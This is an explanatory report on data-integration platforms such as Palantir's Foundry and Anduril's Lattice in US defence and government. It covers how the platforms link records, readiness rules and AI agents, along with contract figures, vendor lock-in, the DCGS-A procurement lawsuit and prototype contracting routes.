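# AI Analytics Platforms in US Government and Defence: Adoption, Lock-in and Oversight

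## What these platforms are and who buys them

A data-integration platform is software that connects separate data sources, gives them a common structure and runs applications on the combined data. US military and intelligence agencies use such platforms to choose targets and track supplies, civilian agencies to manage immigration cases, and companies to run factories and supply chains. Palantir Technologies, which began in 2003 with software for American counter-terrorism work, is the best-documented supplier. Several of its rivals are also its partners.

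To see what the software does, suppose an army brigade wants to know how many of its tanks could move on Thursday. Mechanics log faults in one system, the depot counts spare parts in another, and the personnel office keeps training records in a third. Each system is a separate database, so a search in one doesn't return records from the other two. A cloud service rents out the computers that all three run on, but doesn't connect the databases. A chatbot can write fluently about tank maintenance, but without a connection to the records it cannot tell the brigade how many tanks could move.

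A data-integration platform matches the three sets of records. One screen shows that tank 12 has a trained crew and lacks only a fuel pump, and that a depot forty miles away has the pump in stock. An officer can click "order" to send the instruction back to the supply system. An AI model connected to the platform can search the same records and draft the same order, within the permissions the brigade has set. Suppliers call the map of tanks, crews, parts and permitted actions an ontology. These products are harder to tell apart in practice than in the example, because database and cloud companies also sell connecting tools, and a chatbot with access to the right records starts to resemble a small platform.

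The data normally belong to the customer. In its annual report to US regulators for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Palantir says that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and that customers integrate data they can already access. Government agencies have access to a good deal of data, some of it through commercial purchases. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, note that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, and that the Coast Guard has bought a tool that gathers social media posts.

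### Suppliers and products

Palantir sells four main products. Foundry, the general-purpose one, combines and cleans data and lets customers build applications on them. Gotham is for defence and intelligence work, and Toh and Ayoub describe it as the tool the military uses to display what Foundry has organised, identify targets and decide which forces to send. AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform), introduced in 2023, connects large language models to a customer's data and operations. Apollo installs and updates the other three, on a cloud service or on a customer's own machines. Customers can bundle all four, so the product names matter less than they seem to. Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, the military's platform for intelligence, targeting and command.

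Palantir's software runs on top of other companies' language models. The Information reported in 2026 that this keeps Palantir's costs low: in the first half of the year its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash, while it spent only $22 million on capital equipment. The models a platform calls on make up its model layer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all won Defense Department agreements in 2025 to develop military uses of their models, and Anthropic has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

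Anduril Industries, which the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and others founded in 2017, came to data integration from hardware. Its platform, Lattice, starts from sensors and machines in the field, whereas Foundry starts from an organisation's records. Lattice first connected the cameras and sensors on surveillance towers along the Mexican border and alerted Border Patrol agents when something moved. The border now has more than 300 of those towers, which cost around $861 million. Anduril's drones also use Lattice to communicate with each other and with their operators, and the Space Force uses it to combine surveillance data from orbit.

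Large cloud companies supply the computing and storage beneath these platforms. In 2022 the Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a joint contract for these services, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. The intelligence agencies have a separate arrangement with the same four companies and IBM, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. A platform such as Palantir's Foundry can run on these clouds, so a cloud company may host and help sell Palantir's software on one contract and offer competing data tools on another.

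The Defense Department also has its own platform, Advana, which contractors built to combine financial, personnel and logistics records from across the armed services. Advana counts as a competitor to Palantir, because Palantir says it fundamentally competes with software that customers try to develop in-house.

Some of these companies are both competitors and partners. Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?* reports that Palantir and Anduril announced a partnership in December 2024, although their battlefield data products partly compete. Shield AI, which makes software that flies drones, competes with Anduril and works with Palantir. Toh and Ayoub add that Shield AI and the drone-boat maker Saildrone both rely on Palantir for key components, so Palantir can gain when another company wins the contract. The number of firms in this market therefore overstates how many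 independent choices a buyer has.

### The buyers

The largest buyer is the Department of Defense. President Trump signed an executive order in September 2025 that lets it call itself the Department of War, and it now uses that name on its websites and in press releases, but only Congress can change the statutory name. Every branch of the armed forces has bought Palantir software, and so have several combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare. In the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses it to manage investigations, and the Coast Guard, a military service also in the department, bought it to help manage the response to Covid-19. Some local police departments have also been customers. Palantir counted 954 customers worldwide at the end of 2025, including car manufacturers, oil and gas operators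 and health authorities.

Palantir attributes the demand to the speed of its software and the poor record of the alternative. It says its software can be ready in days, while an in-house project may take months or years, and it cites a US military department that spent more than $1 billion on a business-management system that was never delivered. This comparison comes from the seller, and it is hard to reconcile with Palantir's description, in the same filing, of its typical target as a large institution with high installation costs, complex data and a long sales cycle. Most likely, a first working application takes days and spreading the platform through an organisation takes far longer.

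### How an agency buys software

In the textbook process, an office first writes a requirement stating what it needs and why. A contracting officer, an official with legal authority to commit the government's money, studies what the market offers and publishes a solicitation. Companies bid, and the agency scores the bids against criteria it announced in advance, then awards the contract. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, or go to court. A security official must also grant the software an authority to operate before it may run on a government network.

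Software contracts commonly cover an initial period of about a year, followed by option years that the agency can take up without a new competition. When the options run out, the agency can hold a new competition or negotiate with its current supplier, and any dependence on that supplier would show at this stage.

Agencies often use legal alternatives to the standard procurement process. They can buy commercial items, meaning products of a type sold on the ordinary market, under lighter rules. They can award a contract to one company without competition, known as a sole-source award, normally with a written justification. For prototypes, they can sign an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. A department can also negotiate an enterprise agreement, a single contract under which all its offices order a supplier's products on preset terms.

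News reports about these deals usually lead with the contract ceiling, which is the most an agency may spend under the contract, not an amount it has to spend. The obligation is a firmer figure because it is the sum the agency has legally bound itself to pay so far. Toh and Ayoub list both figures for dozens of contracts, and the difference between them varies greatly.

| Contract | Start | Obligated | Ceiling |
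|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir: Army enterprise agreement | July 2025 | $71 million | $10 billion |
| Palantir: Maven Smart System development | June 2024 | $293 million | $1.275 billion |
| Palantir: immigration case management | September 2022 | $139 million | $159 million |
| Palantir: Army Vantage, a logistics and readiness platform | December 2019 | $550 million | $571 million |
| Anduril: border surveillance towers | July 2020 | $862 million | $2 billion |

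Palantir's two older contracts in the table had nearly reached their ceilings when Toh and Ayoub published in March 2026. The Army agreement, which drew the most attention, had reached less than one per cent of its ceiling, but it was less than a year old and may still reach it. Some contracts never do. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, got no effective prototype, and later reassigned the contract to Anduril.

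A program of record is an approved acquisition programme with its own continuing place in the defence budget. A pilot project has to secure new funding each year, often from money Congress meant for experiments, and can end simply because nobody renews it. Maven has become a program of record, so ending it would take a decision.

### The size of the business

The sums are small by the standards of military spending. Using procurement data, Toh and Ayoub count $903 million in defence revenue for Palantir and $912 million for Anduril in fiscal 2025, the government's budget year that ended on 30 September 2025. Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, took in $76 billion, more than eighty times as much as either. The two newer companies stand out for their growth. Palantir's defence revenue was $15 million in 2011, and its median yearly increase between fiscal 2016 and 2025 was 54 per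 cent, compared with 143 per cent for Anduril, which started from a lower base.

Palantir's own accounts give a much larger figure for government work. *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports from the company's earnings release that it earned $953 million from the US government between July and September 2026. That is more than Toh and Ayoub count for all of fiscal 2025. Growth explains part of the gap, since *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the figure for the same quarter of 2025 at $486 million. Growth cannot explain all of it, because that earlier quarter, the last of fiscal 2025, alone comes to more than half of Toh and Ayoub's total for the year.

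The rest probably comes from what each count includes. Toh and Ayoub count defence contracts, while Palantir's figure covers the whole US government, including immigration enforcement and health agencies. Public records omit classified purchases, a limit Toh and Ayoub acknowledge for military AI spending in general, and Palantir has worked for intelligence agencies since its founding. These records also tend to credit money to the company that signed the contract, so work Palantir does as a subcontractor may appear under another firm's name. Contract databases record money when an agency commits it, whereas a company books revenue as it delivers. The Brennan Center's number is better for comparing defence contractors with each other, and Palantir's is better for seeing how much of the company's business comes from the US government.

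That share is now about two-fifths. Palantir's total revenue for the quarter was $2.31 billion, of which US commercial customers brought in $984 million, more than the US government for the first time. In 2025, governments worldwide had supplied 54 per cent of its $4.5 billion in revenue. The top twenty customers accounted for roughly two-fifths of that year's revenue, paying an average of $93.9 million each, up from $64.6 million the year before, and customers that stay tend to spend more.

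When existing customers spend more, they may find the software so useful that they want more of it, or they may be locked in, meaning that switching costs keep them with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Revenue figures alone are not enough to tell which. Switching costs are everything a buyer must spend or give up to move, beyond the new supplier's price, such as retraining staff, rebuilding applications and running two systems side by side for a year. Every established system has some. An outsider cannot tell a satisfied customer with high switching costs from a trapped one until the customer tries to leave or the supplier raises its price.

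To tell them apart, one has to know how a platform becomes embedded in an organisation's daily work and what it has cost buyers who tried to leave. Even if leaving were free, somebody would still have to check how officials use the software, because the same software that finds a fuel pump can select a target for an air strike or a person for deportation.

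## How a platform joins data, decisions and AI models

Suppose the brigade's commander now asks which of four tanks could deploy within 72 hours. Tank 12 still lacks its fuel pump. To answer, the platform has to copy records from several systems, match them, apply a rule for what counts as ready, show the result and send any order back. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, an overview from July 2026 that a language model wrote and Palantir's engineers checked, explains how Foundry handles each step.

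### Collecting and matching the records

A connector is a ready-made link to a source system. It copies records into Foundry on a schedule or as they change. Three systems hold data relevant to tank 12, but they share no identifier.

| Source system | What it records | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Fuel pump failed on Monday; tank cannot run | Serial number 4471 |
| Supply depot | Two fuel pumps in stock, 24 hours away | Part number 88-210 |
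| Personnel | Four crew members, all qualified | Tank name B-12 |

In practice, the Army's maintenance records would come from the Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army). The U.S. Army's *A New Platoon Leader's Guide to Maintenance* explains how to read the system's equipment status report, which must show any problem with a unit's equipment.

The company that makes a source system can set conditions on how a platform connects to it. SAP, which sells business software for purchasing, stock and staff records, requires customers who use Palantir's connectors to route the traffic through SAP's gateway by 31 December 2026. A Palantir customer may therefore depend on an older supplier as well.

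Next, programs called transforms clean the records and match them. One transform might use the brigade's equipment list to establish that serial number 4471 and B-12 refer to the same tank, and another might match the failed pump to the depot's part number. Foundry records which sources and code produced each table, so an analyst who doubts a figure can trace it back. The customer can also set checks that stop an update when a value is impossible, such as an odometer reading that has gone down.

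Impossible values are common. *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,516 observations of Army bulldozers and found more than 82 per cent of the observations useless. Roughly 62 per cent of the vehicles had obvious anomalies, such as falling odometer readings. An automatic check can reject such a reading but cannot supply the true one. The paper, written by Army captains who work on data and AI, concludes that moving records into Vantage, the Army's Palantir platform, does not fix soldiers' data-entry errors.

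### The ontology and the rule for "ready"

Foundry then maps the cleaned tables to its ontology. Each row becomes an object, such as tank 12, and each column becomes a property, such as the tank's serial number. Links connect the tank to its crew, its fault and the part it needs. Palantir also supplies templates for military objects. One template records what a unit needs, such as 20 sets of night-vision goggles, and another records how many it has and what condition they are in.

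An ordinary database can hold objects and links too, but Palantir's *The Ontology system* says the ontology also contains the actions people can take, the logic behind those actions and the security rules that govern them. The company compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs.

None of the three source systems can say whether a tank will be ready in 72 hours, so somebody has to write a rule. Suppose the brigade counts a tank as ready if it has a fully qualified crew and

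*d* + *r* ≤ 72,

where *d* is the number of hours until the last missing part arrives and *r* is the number of hours the repair takes. Tank 12 needs 24 hours for the pump and 8 for the repair, which makes 32, so it passes. In Foundry an engineer could write this rule as a function, a short program in Python or TypeScript that reads the objects and returns an answer. The commander would see a screen like this:

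| Tank | Fault | Part arrives in | Repair takes | Crew | Ready within 72 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | – | – | Qualified | Yes, now |
| 12 | Fuel pump | 24 hours | 8 hours | Qualified | Yes, in 32 hours |
| 13 | Transmission | 60 hours | 20 hours | Qualified | No, needs 80 hours |
| 14 | None | – | – | Gunner's qualification has lapsed | No |

Two of the four tanks pass. With the same records, only one would pass under a stricter rule that counted only tanks able to leave now, and three would pass under a looser rule that ignored crews.

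The rule also depends on where its numbers come from. The brigade could take repair times from the charts in the Army's technical manuals, or estimate them from the hours that mechanics log. Callahan and colleagues found that over half of the labour entries in a typical month were 0.1 or 0.2 hours, often for jobs listed in the charts at several hours. They suspect that soldiers enter arbitrary values to meet a daily reporting requirement. If the platform estimated from such entries that fitting a new transmission takes 12 minutes, it would show tank 13 as ready in just over 60 hours.

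### From the screen to the order

Staff with little programming experience can build the commander's screen in Workshop, a Foundry tool for assembling tables, maps and buttons. Programmers can also write a separate application with Palantir's developer kit, which lets outside software read the objects and submit actions.

When an officer clicks "order" beside tank 12, Foundry runs an action. The action's definition sets out what the officer must fill in, the conditions for submitting it and the changes that follow. This action marks the pump in Foundry as ordered and sends a parts request to the maintenance system. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two ways to arrange those steps, which differ in what happens when something fails.

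With the "writeback" setting, Foundry sends the request to the maintenance system before changing its own records. If the request fails, the officer sees an error and nothing changes in Foundry. With the "side effect" setting, Foundry updates its own records first and then sends the request. The officer sees no error if that request fails, so the screen could show a pump on its way that nobody has ordered. With writeback, the maintenance system can accept a request that Foundry then fails to record, and somebody might order a second pump as a result.

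Permissions apply throughout. Foundry can hide individual rows or columns, so a mechanic might see the fault on tank 12 but not the crew's personnel records. It can also prompt users for a written justification before a sensitive action, and it keeps audit logs. SAP's integration with Foundry records each change under the name of the person who made it. With a similar arrangement, an auditor could see which officer ordered the pump.

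An AI agent works through the same objects, permissions and actions. If the officer asked which tanks could leave, the agent's language model would call the readiness function, using either the officer's permissions or those of the agent's project. The brigade can require a person to approve the agent's orders or let the agent submit them itself. It can also schedule the agent to run every morning. Agents built with other companies' tools, including Anthropic's and Microsoft's, can also connect, but they can change the data only through actions the customer defined in advance.

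In this set-up the language model can be replaced without changing what "ready" means, because the function contains the rule. The agent will repeat any mistake in that function. Palantir also allows functions that call a language model, in which case the model's judgement becomes part of the rule.

### What a customer can take elsewhere

Palantir's *Interoperability* presents the platform as open at every layer. The claim is better supported for data and data-cleaning code than for what customers build on the platform. Palantir's documentation seldom describes what the software lacks, so the table's right-hand column is partly inference.

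| Layer | What the customer can take | What it must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and cleaned data | Files in their original format or in open formats such as Parquet and Iceberg | Connections to source systems and update schedules |
| Transformation code | Programs in Python, SQL or Java, from a standard Git code store | Calls to Palantir's own software libraries |
| Object definitions | A structured text file in JSON format | The same definitions in another product's format |
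| Action logic | Function code and a readable description of each action | Links to objects, checks on submission and connections to outside systems |
| Permissions | User accounts from the customer's own login system; a readable copy of the settings | Rules for each object, row and action |
| Applications | Source code written with the developer kit | Workshop screens, and the services that any application calls |
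| AI agents | The customer's own models and accounts with model suppliers | The agent's access to objects and actions |

Documentation from another company, Databricks, supports the claim about data. Its *Palantir Foundry catalog federation* explains how users of the Databricks platform can query Foundry's tables from outside Foundry. Moving the data permanently takes more work. According to Palantir's *Exports*, some destinations don't support the standard export tools, and a table export fails if a column contains lists or nested records. Someone with the information security officer role must also help to switch exports on. An engineer can get around most of the technical limits by exporting raw files or writing custom code, and the approval step is a reasonable precaution for sensitive records.

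The best evidence on moving code comes from the seller, Palantir (2022), which published a case study of an unnamed US agency that hired a software consultancy to copy part of a Foundry pipeline to another platform and run it there. The copy produced the same results as the original. Foundry was the more open of the two platforms, because the other could not export its own logic during the test. But the consultants had to consult Palantir to reproduce the libraries the code relied on, and the study reports no attempt to move actions, permissions or applications. On this evidence, the brigade could take the code that matches serial number 4471 to B-12, but would have to build a new order button.

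Object definitions fall between those two cases. Palantir's *Export, edit, and import an Ontology* explains how to save the definitions as a JSON file and load them back into Foundry, and warns users not to depend on the file's structure because it may change. In a Palantir user forum post, *Is there a native RDF or OWL export for the Ontology?*, developers point out that Palantir promises export in RDF and OWL, two open standards for such definitions, in a white paper but describes only JSON in its documentation. The developers built their own converter. Of Foundry's 22 property types, 11 translated directly and 7 had no counterpart in any published standard, so the standards are part of the difficulty.

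A customer can read the definitions in its Palantir model through Palantir's programming interface and rewrite them for another product. The rewriting takes skilled labour, and the brigade would have to test whether the new version still counted two tanks. Stardog's *Data Sovereignty*, a blog post by a company selling a competing approach, argues that a customer who cannot practically reproduce its model elsewhere may own only the raw materials, but this understates what the customer has.

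### Who decides what "ready" means

Even a brigade that never plans to leave has reason to care about the rule, because whoever writes it determines whether the commander hears "one", "two" or "three". Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that the military has given up this power, and that suppliers own the definitions of terms such as "threat", "readiness" and "escalation" in its command platforms and can change them without notice. Kamien discloses a commercial interest as founder and chief executive of Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients.

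Kamien worries that the military adopts the software's categories as its own. Once a platform flags a threat, the label enters briefings, and officers debate how to respond without asking where it came from. In his experience, most senior leaders assume that the categories follow published doctrine, and few have seen the definitions. He imagines a warning threshold that engineers set with one adversary in mind. A different adversary moves its forces, and a regional analyst recognises preparations for a crisis while the screen still shows green. Because the definitions are proprietary, she cannot show her commander where the software's assumptions differ from her judgement.

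This is plausible, but Kamien gives no documented case of a supplier changing a military definition without permission. Readiness is also one of his weaker examples, since the Army has its own definitions. *Maintenance Forms*, an Army training lesson, classes equipment as "not mission capable" if it cannot perform any one of its combat missions, and refers mechanics to the technical manual for the faults that count. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010) provides for raising and lowering a unit's readiness rating. When Foundry copies tank 12's status from the maintenance system, it also copies the Army's category.

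His argument applies better to the 72-hour forecast. Someone has to decide whether to count a tank whose pump has not yet arrived, and that could easily be an engineer working from a rough description of what the commander wants. Decisions like this can be hard to spot on a screen. In a programming example, Palantir labels a flight alert "High" when the delay exceeds four hours and "Medium" when it exceeds two. A user who sees only "High" cannot tell that someone chose four hours as the threshold.

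Palantir says in its 2022 case study that customers "retain full control over their data and logic". The software lets a customer's staff edit object types, write their own functions, test changes on a separate copy and have a colleague approve them before they take effect. An officer needs the right permissions and training to do any of this. Palantir also places its own engineers with customers to help build these systems, so a customer may have formal control over a rule that only a Palantir engineer fully understands.

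Palantir offers ready-made military definitions of units, equipment, targets and collateral damage assessments, which it says it "persistently modifies" "alongside the Services". This supports Kamien's claim that a supplier helps to write the military's categories, but it also means that the armed forces take part. Many of the definitions are templates that specify what information a record should contain. For example, a template can include a priority field for every target without determining which targets come first.

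Other companies can use the developer kit to build applications on these definitions, within the permissions the customer grants. The military can then choose between applications from different suppliers, but Palantir's definitions may become harder to replace because each new application relies on them.

Kamien expects AI to make the problem worse. A coding assistant that tidies up a program might rename a category or merge two thresholds without accounting for their specific military meaning. Palantir offers outside AI coding assistants more than 70 tools for building and modifying an ontology's types, which would allow such changes. A human reviewer can stop a bad change, but would notice it only if they knew the term's military meaning.

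Kamien proposes a joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars to approve definitions and thresholds across platforms. This would go beyond the ontology standards that Congress called for in the fiscal 2026 defence law. He would also put expiry dates on important facts. If a database lists a building as a military facility, somebody would have to check it again before a strike, in case it has become a school. The brigade could likewise require a recent inspection before relying on tank 11's "ready now" status.

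Even if the military owned the definitions, the supplier would keep some influence. *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), by the graduate student Yilma Makonnen in Small Wars Journal, argues that platforms also shape judgement through the data they include and the alerts they rank first. Makonnen acknowledges that the platforms' logs can make a decision easier to reconstruct.

A second system that uses a different rule can help protect against a bad one. The Army has the basis for such a check on vehicles. *The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025) describes how the Army's logistics command built dashboards with Microsoft software on the same GCSS-Army data, and is using 12 years of those records to develop fleet readiness forecasts. A commander who doubts one count could compare it with the other. But if the two systems define "ready" differently, headquarters may waste time arguing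 about which count to use, and Kamien himself complains that no one is responsible when three programmes define readiness in three ways.

A single platform would remove that conflict, which is a good argument for standardising. The Defense Department is moving in this direction. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The department is also extending it to readiness, supply and budget data. If every headquarters used the same rule, they would all get the same count of ready tanks, but they would have no second count to reveal an error in the rule.

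## How platforms first get in: commercial-product law, pilots and prototype deals

The Army spent more than a decade building its own intelligence platform before it bought one from Palantir. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was supposed to bring all the Army's intelligence software into one programme, so that analysts could track enemy people, units and equipment in one place. The first development contract dates from 2001, and Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman all worked on the system. Its faults gave Palantir a chance to offer its own platform, and the lawsuit that followed clarified what an agency must do before it pays for custom software.

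### The Army's own system

In May and June 2012 a brigade at Fort Stewart, Georgia, tried a new version of DCGS-A under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judged it not effective, not suitable and not survivable against cyberattack. DOT&E's report for that year, *DCGS-A*, attributes much of the trouble to the layout. The software that matched intelligence reports ran only in a top-secret area, although most of the reports were classified at the lower level of Secret. Analysts had to pass barbed wire and guards to get from one area to the other. The problem had not appeared in an earlier laboratory test because only one door separated the two areas there. Failures and restarts also interrupted operators about every eight hours, often forcing them to redo lost work.

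A later release did better, and by the time Palantir sued, the system worked well enough to outperform its reputation. In a 2015 test at Fort Bliss, Texas, soldiers found all ten sets of clues testers had hidden in the database and drew the right conclusions within hours. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* report for 2015 rates this release operationally effective, though users scored it poorly for ease of use and the Army's network still left it open to cyberattack.

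Estimates of its cost vary. Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012) puts spending at more than $2.3 billion by that year. Brill (2017), in *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement*, puts it at nearly $6 billion by the end of 2014 and says the Army was spending $550 million a year on upkeep and upgrades in 2010. Two more years at that rate would add only about $1.1 billion, so the totals probably count different things. His article, written for Fortune, is the fullest account of the dispute and strongly favours Palantir. Brill discloses that he is a friend of David Boies, whose law firm represented the company.

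### Selling to units in the field

Douglas Philippone, a former Army Ranger who ran Palantir's defence sales, made no progress with the Pentagon's procurement officials, so he approached troops in the field. In 2009 a Special Forces unit in Iraq bought licences with discretionary funds, for what he says was less than $100,000. By the end of 2010 more than three dozen units had the software, most of them in the Special Forces and the Marines, and none of these sales needed an Army-wide decision.

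Army units that wanted Palantir but could not pay for it filed urgent requests, which let commanders ask for equipment without waiting for the normal budget process. Michael Flynn, then the senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent one in July 2010. Brill counts 28 such requests over four years. Procurement officials answered that DCGS-A already did much of what the units wanted and would soon do the rest. They also complained that Palantir's salesmen were soliciting the requests, and Brill concedes that this was often true. Requests that the salesmen prompted are weaker evidence of demand, even if the officers sincerely wanted the product.

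In April 2012 the Army's test command drafted a report in which 96 per cent of personnel using Palantir called it effective and easy to use. According to documents from the lawsuit, officials ordered copies of the draft destroyed and replaced it with a version that left out the praise and the recommendation to install Palantir servers. The 96 per cent figure covers only people already using Palantir, so it does not show how the product would have performed against DCGS-A in the same test.

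### The lawsuit

When the Army planned the next version of DCGS-A, Palantir argued that it should buy a finished platform. The legal basis was the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which tells agencies to buy commercial items "to the maximum extent practicable". A commercial item is a product of a type that people outside government customarily use for their own purposes, and that its maker has sold or offered to the public. Minor changes for federal use don't disqualify it. Before asking for bids on a contract above a set value, an agency must research the market and determine whether there are commercial items that

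- meet its requirements,
- could meet them after modification, or
- could meet them if the agency changed the requirements to a reasonable extent.

Under the third test, an agency that has written a requirement no existing product satisfies must still ask whether it could relax the requirement.

The Army had good reason to think a commercial product might meet its needs. In July 2014 a market study it had commissioned from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, recommended buying a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform, then adding other applications. Another Army analysis, in July 2015, also favoured a mix of commercial and custom software. Officials had rated Palantir capable of managing the data and partly capable of combining intelligence reports. But the Army's market research report, also from July 2015, concluded that it could not buy the system as a commercial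 product because three features were not on the market. The report gave no support for this conclusion and did not discuss whether a supplier could modify a product or the Army could modify its requirements.

In December 2015 the Army invited companies to bid to develop the system over six years for their costs plus a fee. Such contracts require an accounting system that tracks costs to government standards. Palantir sold at a fixed price and had no such accounting system. The Army argued that Palantir could have bid but chose not to. Judge Marian Blank Horn (2016), in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, called this "somewhat disingenuous", because offering a finished product at a fixed price would have broken the terms of the solicitation.

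Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rejected the protest in May 2016. According to Brill, GAO held that the law left the Army discretion to decide whether commercial items met its needs. Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on 30 June. The next day, six months after asking for bids, the Army formally found that the system was not a commercial item.

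Horn ruled that the Army had acted arbitrarily and barred it from awarding the contract until it followed the 1994 law. The Army warned that delay would leave analysts with ageing software. Horn replied that the existing system was running and that the Army expected development to take a long time, so a pause to check the market would do little harm.

The government appealed to the Federal Circuit and lost in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). The judges accepted that agencies deserve deference and that no rule requires them to document this determination. But a court has to be able to see how the agency reached its decision, and the Army's file contained only a bare conclusion. The judges said they were "not suggesting that the Army must choose Palantir". Horn had declined to find that Army officials acted in bad faith.

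The ruling governs how an agency decides, so an agency that compares the available products and gives sound reasons for rejecting them can still build its own. Philippone complained in 2017 that the Army could comply on paper and then write requirements that excluded Palantir.

### A small first order

The Army changed its approach before the appeal was over. In March 2018 it chose proposals from Palantir and Raytheon over seven others for a ten-year contract worth up to $876 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peter Thiel’s Palantir wins $876-million U.S. Army contract for battlefield software* (2018). Defense Daily's *Palantir, Raytheon To Share $876 Million Contract For Army Battle Management System* reports that this time the contract called for a commercial item at a fixed price.

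The two companies then competed for the first order, and Army analysts spent about a year evaluating both products. The system had to run on an ordinary laptop, work with a poor connection or none, and be simple enough to learn in eight hours, whereas DCGS-A had required 80 hours of training. Defense News' *Palantir who successfully sued the Army just won a major Army contract* (2019) reports that Palantir won, and that the Army called the method "try, buy, decide".

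The first order was worth about $20 million, just over two per cent of the ceiling. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army* reports that it had generated $16.3 million by the next round. Six companies bid in that round, and Palantir had to share the resulting contract with the British defence firm BAE Systems and compete with it for orders. The new software replaced DCGS-A only in battalions, and DOT&E notes that it worked alongside the older system. Palantir gained a place in a program of record, but the Army still had other suppliers.

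The preference for commercial products has since become stronger. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes 2025 presidential orders directing agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable, and new procurement rules to match. In MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*, the GAO procurement lawyer Ralph White explains that the government generally does not ask a commercial seller about its costs or profits. He gives the example of an electric fan, whose price is limited by the ordinary market. The market has less effect on the price of software that few buyers outside the military need in the same form, and Toh and Ayoub point out that the Defense Department has treated Maven Smart System licences as commercial too.

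### Prototypes that become products

An agency that is unsure what it needs can sign an other transaction agreement (OTA) for a prototype. Congress created this authority in 1989 as a pilot programme to attract universities and other partners that did not normally work with the military. The two sides negotiate most of the terms, including who owns the resulting technology. The company does not need the special accounting systems that kept Palantir out of the DCGS-A competition. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were OTAs, each worth up to $200 million.

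The U.S. Code lets the military move from a prototype to production without a new competition if the prototype agreement provides for this, the military chose the participants through competitive procedures, and the participants completed the prototype successfully. For certain deals, a senior official must also find that the arrangement is essential to critical national security objectives, and notify Congress in writing.

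Suppose the Army wants software that predicts which tanks will break down. Five companies compete for a $3 million prototype, and the winner spends a year working with one brigade. If the prototype succeeds, the Army can give that company a $300 million contract to supply every brigade, without letting the other four bid again. The Army avoids holding a second competition for software its soldiers already use, and the company has a reason to invest in a small trial. But the only competition took place when the contract was worth one per cent of its eventual value and the Army knew least about what it wanted. One of the losing companies may also have developed better software by the end of the year.

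The Defense Department cannot tell how many prototypes led to something soldiers use. The military can move a prototype into production under a production OTA or a standard contract, and the department does not track which standard contracts began as prototypes. GAO examined 18 weapon systems and found that officials planned to use standard contracts for ten of them. It also found that the department committed more than $16 billion to prototype OTAs in fiscal 2024 and $2 billion to production OTAs, but the ratio of these figures is not a success rate because it leaves out production under standard contracts.

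Toh and Ayoub cite GAO figures that show spending on OTAs rising from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025) puts the fiscal 2024 total at $18.4 billion across all agencies and notes that the usual totals for federal contracts exclude this money. The tenfold rise is a poor guide to the spread of data platforms because it covers weapons and other technology as well as software. Toh and Ayoub also report that most of the money has gone to the large traditional contractors. The law favours "nontraditional" suppliers but defines the term so broadly that these companies often qualify.

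In a commercial solutions opening, an agency publishes a problem it wants solved, and companies propose their own solutions instead of bidding against a detailed specification. A brigade could ask for help predicting breakdowns without first deciding whether it needed a new database, a forecasting model or better sensors. But officials may then have to compare quite different products with no common standard. The government treats whatever it buys this way as commercial.

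In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to use commercial solutions openings and OTAs by default when it buys software. The immediate effect on OTAs was modest. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* counts 2,069 awards and changes to OTAs between April and June 2025, up less than five per cent from 1,979 in the same months of 2024. These counts don't measure the money involved, however, and three months is a short time to change how a department buys.

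### Engineers, free trials and extra features

Suppliers combine these legal routes with their own ways of getting in. Palantir places engineers with its customers, a practice the software industry calls forward deployment. In the tank example, an engineer might spend several weeks with the brigade's mechanics, connecting the maintenance and supply records, building a first screen and correcting it each time a mechanic complains. The brigade gets working software before anyone has written a full specification.

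Many agencies need this help. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2026 study said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, some had struggled even to write the criteria for choosing a supplier. But an agency without its own experts may rely on the seller's engineer to tell it what it needs. It may also credit the software with results that came from the engineer's skilled work, and find after the trial that it has to keep paying for an engineer.

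A free offer lets an agency start using a product before it has to pay. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited period after a series of serious cyberattacks, and had sent consultants to install them. When the period ended, agencies had to start paying or remove protections they had come to rely on. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request for better security. The upgrades could have met a real need and also been a good way to win paying customers, since a supplier can afford to give a product away if it expects most users to stay.

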